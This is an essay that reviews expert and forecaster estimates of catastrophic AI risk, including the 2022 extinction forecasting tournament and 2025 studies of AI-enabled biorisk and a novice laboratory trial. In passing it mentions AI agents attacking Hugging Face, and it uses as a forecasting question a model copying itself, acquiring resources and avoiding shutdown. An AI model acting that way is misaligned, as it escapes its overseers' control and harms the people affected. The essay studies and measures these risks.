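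The institute's main headline is that 61% of experts put the risk at or above the level they consider acceptable. That percentage is based on the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, which leaves 25 who clearly thought the risk too high. The result still matters because these experts have experience of weighing one danger against another.

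The respondents had also finished answering before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili thinks that summer's incidents would have changed the results.

The threshold of 10 million deaths is only about an eightieth of the one the forecasters used, the death of a tenth of humanity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used an even lower threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. This was a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so a bad series of cyberattacks might qualify without killing anyone.

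### Who counts as an expert

Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that AI researchers are not automatically experts in AI safety, just as software developers are not necessarily experts in cybersecurity. That is true, but he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and his criterion favours people who are worried. The estimate depends heavily on who counts as an expert. It will be high if only safety specialists count, and lower if everyone with a conference paper does, partly because that group includes people who can't remember thinking about the subject.

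An estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how capable AI systems will become, whether they will pursue goals that nobody intended, whether people will use them as weapons, and whether governments and companies will react in time. Machine-learning researchers know most about capabilities, safety researchers have thought most about unintended goals, and security officials have relevant experience of weapons and of how institutions react. None of these groups is expert in the whole problem, so it makes sense to trust each group more on its own part than on its overall percentage.

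The surveys differ in their respondents and questions, so the results in the table do not show which groups are more worried.

| Survey | Population | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI-related papers | Greatest worry about AI, in their own words | 4,260 analysed; 3,718 answered this question | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
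| Field | Machine-learning researchers and engineers, with some safety researchers | Agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 111 | 43% agreed |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security professionals | Chance that AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 111 | 26% gave 10% or more |
| Saeri and colleagues | International AI experts | Chance of a catastrophe within five years, including large financial losses | 272 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

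## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Unlike surveys, which people answer alone and usually within minutes, the tournament paid specialists and superforecasters to debate the dangers facing humanity. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, hoped that the subject experts and the skilled forecasters would come to agree, but they didn't. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

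### Four rounds of forecasts

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters. (The introduction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two numbers.) Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, so the 3% comes from a small group. The other experts worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

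Karger described four stages to Rodriguez and Harris:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They debated online and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise its own.

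Every participant estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered some of 45 questions about nearer or smaller events, such as AI test scores. They explained their reasons at every stage and wrote millions of words in total.

Accuracy on the tournament's main forecasts was hard to reward because nobody can score them until 2100. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the organisers therefore rewarded things they could check sooner: accurate forecasts of nearer events, arguments that persuaded other participants, and correct guesses about other participants' forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the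 most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

The reward for guessing other people's forecasts is based on the idea that if most participants think carefully and report what they believe, the best way to guess their answers is to think carefully about the same question. But such a reward can't expose a mistake that everyone shares.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For each specific danger, the table gives the median forecast among experts on that danger.

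| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, where both could start from scientists' long records of asteroid impacts. They disagreed most about things that have never happened. The agreement on natural causes counts against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply exaggerate every small probability.

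The experts and superforecasters disagreed little about whether powerful AI was coming and far more about its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction caused by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' estimate. Faster progress in AI would therefore not be enough to make the two groups agree.

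The choice of participants may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who already worried about these dangers may have been more eager to take part. But Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks. These absences would raise the superforecasters' median and lower the experts' median, so a more representative tournament could have produced an even wider gap.

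### How little the debate changed

In the first stage, before participants debated their forecasts, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The relative gap shrank much less, with the experts' estimate falling from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times.

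Only the experts moved towards the other group's view. The superforecasters became slightly less worried after months of exposure to people who were more worried. Karger doesn't put much weight on the experts' change, because news about AI during those months could have caused it. Part of the change may also reflect who stayed, since 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

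Participants blamed the format for some of the stalemate. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. He described his teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames". Another wished for calls where people could find out why they disagreed.

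Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten quotes his complaint that he met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he saw only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, this person began to think the problem might be solvable.

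Some exchanges were about whom to trust. In one that Karger remembers, an expert based a forecast on the estimates of Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. They argued without making progress.

### The forecasts that have come due

By the summer of 2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

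Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
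| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected rapid change in both fields and been lucky with AI.

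Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Tetlock's political experts lost to similar rules. Many of the tournament's questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The forecasters did have some skill, since a sample of the educated public did far worse.

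The organisers also wanted to know whether more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about long-term risks. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each of these risks.

This was probably a weak test. Before the results came in, Karger and his colleagues had found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar forecasts for the next few years. If two people make the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100. A good short-term record therefore doesn't yet help choose between these groups, but this doesn't show that skill is useless for long-range forecasts.

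More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The institute later set up a panel to forecast AI progress every few months, and that panel will produce results sooner.

### Why survival to 2100 would settle almost nothing

Suppose that humanity reaches 2100 and AI has not caused its extinction. That would be only weak evidence between forecasts of 25% and 0.38%, and it is weaker still between the tournament's 3% and 0.38%. The likelihood ratio is

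0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027

Survival would therefore shift the odds by only 2.7% in favour of the less worried forecaster. An observer who previously found both forecasters equally credible would then favour her by 50.7 to 49.3. To favour her by ten to one, the observer would have to watch about 86 separate worlds like ours reach 2100 safely.

The questions about catastrophe are a little more useful for comparing the two groups, because the experts' estimate was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2%. If no such catastrophe happens, the odds shift towards the superforecasters by about 11%. If AI does kill a tenth of humanity, the odds shift towards the experts by a factor of six.

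Nearer events can distinguish between the groups more effectively. The experts thought a gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. That result was therefore stronger evidence about which group predicts AI progress well than seventy-five years of survival would be about which group is right on extinction. But because it is evidence about AI progress, the most helpful addition would be a set of near-term events that both groups also regard as evidence about the danger itself.

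### The search for near-term questions

In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events. It recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views, some of them domain experts and others generalist forecasters. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to try to find the source of their disagreement. The report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, came out in March 2024, and the institute summarised it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

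The concerned participants initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Existential catastrophe included both extinction and a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Each person spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project. Karger thinks that they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet the two groups' views hardly converged. He sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have led them to agree. This makes it less likely that a clumsy online forum caused the original stalemate, though participants in the second study may have engaged with each other's arguments less well than he thinks.

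The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. A question is useful to a forecaster only if it has an answer that she thinks is reasonably likely and that would change her estimate. The study's public data and code, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, include the example of an imaginary forecaster, Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people by 2030. But her estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value for her.

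One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator of AI models, such as METR, would conclude that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it did happen, their estimate of the danger would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

That is a large change for them, but they hardly expect to make it. Their own numbers also determine what they should think if it doesn't happen. The two possibilities have to average out to their current estimate, so without such a finding they should go from 0.1% to

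(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 = 0.09%

By their own account, then, there was a 99% chance that the answer would leave them almost exactly where they began.

The best question the group found would close about one percentage point of the 25-point gap, on average across its possible answers, so about 96% of the disagreement would remain in 2030. A surprising answer could close more of the gap, but even a sceptic who moved to 1% would still be far from 25%.

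The groups agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Karger takes this to mean that the two sides disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous. That is probably part of the explanation, but the thousand-year question also covered milder disasters, such as the loss of half the world's population together with a large fall in human wellbeing. The sceptics' 30% estimate shows that they do not think AI is harmless, but they may expect an eventual disaster short of extinction.

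### Stubbornness or different starting points

A person who doesn't change her mind in a debate may not have heard enough evidence. By Bayes' rule, a superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% needs evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't to justify raising her estimate to 3%. A sceptic needs evidence more than 300 times as likely to justify going from 0.1% to 25%. The debates mostly consisted of arguments, and people who had already considered those arguments had little reason to move that far.

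Several results fit the view that the groups had different starting points, or priors. They agreed about asteroids, where they could start from the same records. Participants who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests a general belief about how fragile civilisation is. The follow-up study found no near-term prediction that accounted for much of the gap between the groups.

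But different priors can't justify every participant's failure to move towards the other side. Many of the superforecasters had probably not met the arguments about AI before, so hearing them should have had some effect. Each side also learned that a large group of intelligent people disagreed with it, which is itself evidence. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 33%. After reading the tournament's results, he reluctantly lowered this to between 20% and 25%, although he thought some of the sceptics' arguments were poor. He noted that the participants had made no such concession to each other.

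In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) lean towards stubbornness as the explanation for the stalemate. They write that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

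This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who believes the danger will arrive in forty years should make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry could also arise because people assume that others think roughly as they do. If the true median estimate is 0.38%, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% will guess 0.1% and miss by about a quarter of a percentage point, while a person who puts it at 10% will miss by almost ten points. The more worried person will look like a much worse judge of opinion, even if she is right about AI.

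The same problem affects another of the tournament's findings, that the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This could mean that the lower estimates are more reliable, but it could equally mean that people with low estimates were closer to the typical answer and so had an easier task.

A fair test would use the method that Tetlock applied to political experts. The follow-up study has already done the first half by recording what participants said they would believe after particular events. Suppose an evaluator concludes by 2030 that a model can copy itself and avoid being switched off. Sceptics who then keep their forecast at 0.1% would be ignoring their earlier answers, and if they say the finding barely counts, they would be using a belief-system defence. Concerned participants will face the same test if 2030 arrives without such a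 finding. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), the journal article on the study, can't yet report the result.

Until then, different priors seem the better explanation for most of the gap, mainly because the two sides agreed closely about near-term events. More debate of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help, though either prior could still be a poor one.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

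The organisers also put the questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited online. The public's median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then asked the same people again, this time for odds, such as one in a thousand, and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than before.

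The examples may explain most of this, although popular accounts usually attribute it to the switch from percentages to odds, which the organisers made at the same time. Karger emphasises the examples. When his team later removed the least likely ones from the list, several people chose the lowest number remaining. They may have meant only that they thought extinction from AI was less likely than any of the examples they had been shown.

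The second set of answers, given after people had learned something about small probabilities, doesn't look any more considered than the first. One in 15 million for extinction from any cause is about 600 times lower than the tournament forecasters' estimate for natural causes alone, which they could base on historical records, so people who chose such a number had probably not thought about natural risks such as asteroids.

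Examples can still make a guess more accurate. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she said less than one in a million. When he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, which is much closer to the real number of about one in 50,000.

Nobody had run the same experiment on the experts or superforecasters by Karger's 2024 interview. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but wasn't reassured. If the odds format lowered the experts' answers by even a factor of a thousand, their 3% would become one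 in 33,000, and the case for urgent action would look very different.

Intelligent people seem to use percentages loosely. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of human extinction from AI. When asked whether she meant the chance was zero, she suggested about 15%.

The experts may also have anchored on earlier estimates they had read. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven such estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' initial median forecast was 6%. The superforecasters ended far below that, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer, but it could have influenced people who had no firm view.

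### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such estimates. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean acting too late. But governments also have to set priorities, and they don't prepare much for an alien invasion, for example. Somebody has to show that a danger deserves attention, and they deny that a probability from a panel of forecasters can show this. In their subtitle, they describe such estimates as speculation that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

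Their objection covers forecasts of rare, unique or distant events, except in purely physical systems. The exception makes sense because an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of motion, and others can check the calculation. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a tested theory of how one would happen, so an estimate of 3% rests on a person's judgement, even though it looks just like the astronomer's number in a policy document.

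After months of debate in the tournament, the experts' estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was still eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' accuracy on shorter-term questions didn't show which of them to trust. When the organisers surveyed the public, changing how they asked the question could change the answers by a factor of 600,000.

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament report, replied while working at the forecasting site Metaculus. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities are useful even for unique events, because they let other people track who has predicted AI progress accurately and can complement scenarios and other methods.

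This is a good reason to ask forecasters about AI progress. It is a weaker reason to ask them about extinction, because so far the people with better records on AI and other near-term questions haven't had noticeably different long-run views. A government could identify the most accurate forecasters in the tournament and still not know whether to plan for a 3% or a 0.38% risk of extinction.

Karger's better defence is that officials already rely on unstated guesses, and that a published estimate gives them something definite to disagree with. AI Impacts defends its surveys in much the same way. Karger doesn't claim that the truth lies between the two groups, and he thinks both could be wrong in the same direction. He also admits that officials find it hard to act on a bare number from strangers, and that American intelligence agencies made little use of accurate crowd forecasts partly because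 decision-makers wanted explanations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to reassuring claims. They favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also suggest that stricter policies could increase the risk. Readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

The two sides are closer on how to use the estimates. Karger recommends trying both groups' estimates and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and a government considers it worth the cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.02 percentage points. The safeguard would lower the chance by 0.3 points on the experts' estimate and by 0.038 on the superforecasters', so the government should adopt it whichever group is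 right. If the safeguard cost more and the government required a reduction of 0.1 points, the decision would depend on which group the government believed. On the public's estimate of one in 30 million, the safeguard would not meet either threshold.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) asks whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger that someone will use it to cause a biological disaster. He calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for such risks but warns that they may be wrong. His results depend heavily on which group's forecasts he uses. Karger thinks the right response to a result like this is to be less confident in the answer.

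Some decisions may not require a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers can ask for judgements in other forms. The tournament left open whether AI deserves more resources than it now gets. Policymakers may not need to choose between the experts and the superforecasters on that question, because both groups made AI a priority for additional spending.

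## Biosecurity experts on pandemics made easier by AI

The 2022 tournament and its follow-up identified few near-term events that would change anyone's mind about extinction. The danger that AI will help someone cause an epidemic is easier to study. It depends on whether AI models are becoming good at solving practical problems in virology and whether a beginner could use this help to succeed in a real laboratory, and researchers can test both. Their tests showed that experts had underestimated the models' test scores but overestimated how much the models would help beginners.

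### The 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts (59%) knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 8,000 times this study's threshold.

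The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The institute then asked how the risk would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. The median rose to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalists gave similar answers. If these risks stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

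The institute asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25% without safeguards. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, so readers can easily think both belong to the same scenario.

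### A threshold that AI crossed early

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio helped to develop. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says that the test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work and that 57 virologists helped to create it. According to OODA Loop, virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

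Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores in other fields too.

The early result matters because the experts' 0.3% estimate makes sense only if they thought that result unlikely. An expert who puts the risk at 1.5% with the new capability and 0.3% overall can give the capability at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the full 0.3%, leaving no risk if AI lacks the capability. Once she learns that AI has it, she should raise her overall estimate to 1.5% to be consistent with her earlier estimates.

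The institute surveyed another 77 people after o3 had reached this level, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The respondents were different people, so nobody necessarily contradicted their own earlier forecast. Some may not have heard about o3's score, and others may have expected safeguards to work. The experts in the first study may also have imagined that an AI equal to the best virologists would be much more capable than a model that does well on 322 questions.

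### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI's knowledge helps people who have to do laboratory work themselves. Their trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence.

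The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training, a lesson on using AI and access to a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

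The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction in success of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

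Other results were more favourable to AI. After seeing the data, the researchers chose to analyse all the tasks together, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This suggests the models helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish.

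### What the experts had predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its second group of respondents to predict the trial's results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results. The table also includes the success rates the trial's designers assumed when choosing its size.

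| | Completed the core tasks with internet only | Completed them with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The trial was too small to measure a modest benefit, but it was large enough to show that the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If each person with AI had a 27% chance of success, about 21 of the 77 should have succeeded. Only four did, and the chance of a result that low would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would be only about one in 300. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was closer. It implied nine successes and there were five, a difference that could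 be due to chance.

The virologists' worst mistake was overestimating beginners. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate. They also expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. This fits well with Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise, because doing laboratory work and predicting how well novices will do it are different skills. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

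### Too quick to infer danger?

One reading is that experts underestimate how fast test scores will rise and overestimate how much the scores mean for the real world. These mistakes could partly cancel out in an overall estimate of risk.

A model's test score can overstate how much it would help a beginner, because experts write the questions and describe each problem in the right technical terms. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and recognise when the advice is bad. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices who used AI on the virology test scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. People can therefore fail to benefit from much of a model's ability even before they enter a laboratory.

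The participants' opinions support the same conclusion. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Like the experts who made forecasts, the group without AI was judging the models without having used them for the tasks.

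### Or was the trial too small and too old?

The other reading is that the trial measured one group of beginners using models that are now out of date. In an account published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. He thinks trials like this might underestimate what AI can do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other developers may take months to build useful tools around it. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong. However, heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers checked for a link between use and success.

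*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, provides the best evidence that newer models might help more. It draws on the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having got a planning step right, and 12 of them completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 later used a plan that could not have worked, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 used a workable plan, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

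Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better. Still, 41% may be too high for beginners in general, since people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the hands-on work. SecureBio helped create the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that the kind of knowledge the test measures matters.

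The trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, since it gave participants a working laboratory and the materials they needed. But it tested only beginners, and Righetti argues that studies of AI helping teams of experts are essential and will be much harder to run. The evidence from computer-based work is more worrying. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on eight sets of digital tasks as novices with only the internet.

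The first reading is better supported for the models of mid-2025, because the forecasts were about those models and were clearly too high. Experts who worry about the models of 2026 or 2028 are not necessarily making the same mistake. A model that gives correct advice could help beginners much more than one that gives plausible but wrong advice, and nobody can tell how much more without another trial.

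The forecasters have already predicted what such a trial would find. After learning the 2025 result, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030. These forecasts could be too low if the forecasters overreacted to one disappointing result.

### Estimates whose condition has been met

The experts gave their 1.5% estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic in answer to a hypothetical question, so it is not a measurement of the risk now that AI has matched the virologists. In the later survey, respondents imagined a repeat trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the first study, a good test score alone had raised the estimate to 1.5%, although success in a laboratory is much closer to the danger. The respondents and scenarios differed, but the comparison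 suggests that the size of such increases depends a lot on whom researchers ask and how.

The middle half of the respondents' initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference that the median does not show. The range became much narrower after they saw the trial's result and each other's forecasts, so the cause could have been either the evidence or a wish to agree.

Of the 65 people who answered again after the trial, 26 (40%) lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although Parry and colleagues say in their summary that most forecasters lowered theirs. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, because a trial of 2025 models is only indirect evidence about an epidemic in 2028. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a lower median, 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%, but they too were estimating a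 risk that the trial had not measured.

As with extinction, waiting would do little to show which estimate is right. An observer who began with no preference would need about 190 years without an epidemic to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by ten to one. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, but investigators might not be able to tell whether AI had contributed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, describes checking such estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge.

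Conditional estimates are still useful as a record of what experts believed would matter. An expert who said that a test score would multiply the risk by five can reasonably leave her estimate of the risk unchanged after AI reaches that score, but she should explain what changed her mind. If she now thinks the test is a poor guide to danger, she can say which result would be a better guide. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a simple model that can make this reasoning visible. It uses historical cases and expert judgement to convert test results into estimates of risk. When a trial gives a better number for one step, a reader can substitute it and see how the total changes.

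The estimates for safeguards may be useful even if the experts exaggerate the danger. If their estimates with and without safeguards are all ten times too high, the safeguards would still remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts could also be wrong about how well the safeguards work, which the laboratory trial did not test.

Righetti proposes running new trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. If researchers also collected forecasts before each trial, biosecurity experts would regularly find out how well they can predict AI's effect on laboratory work, though not how well they can predict an epidemic.

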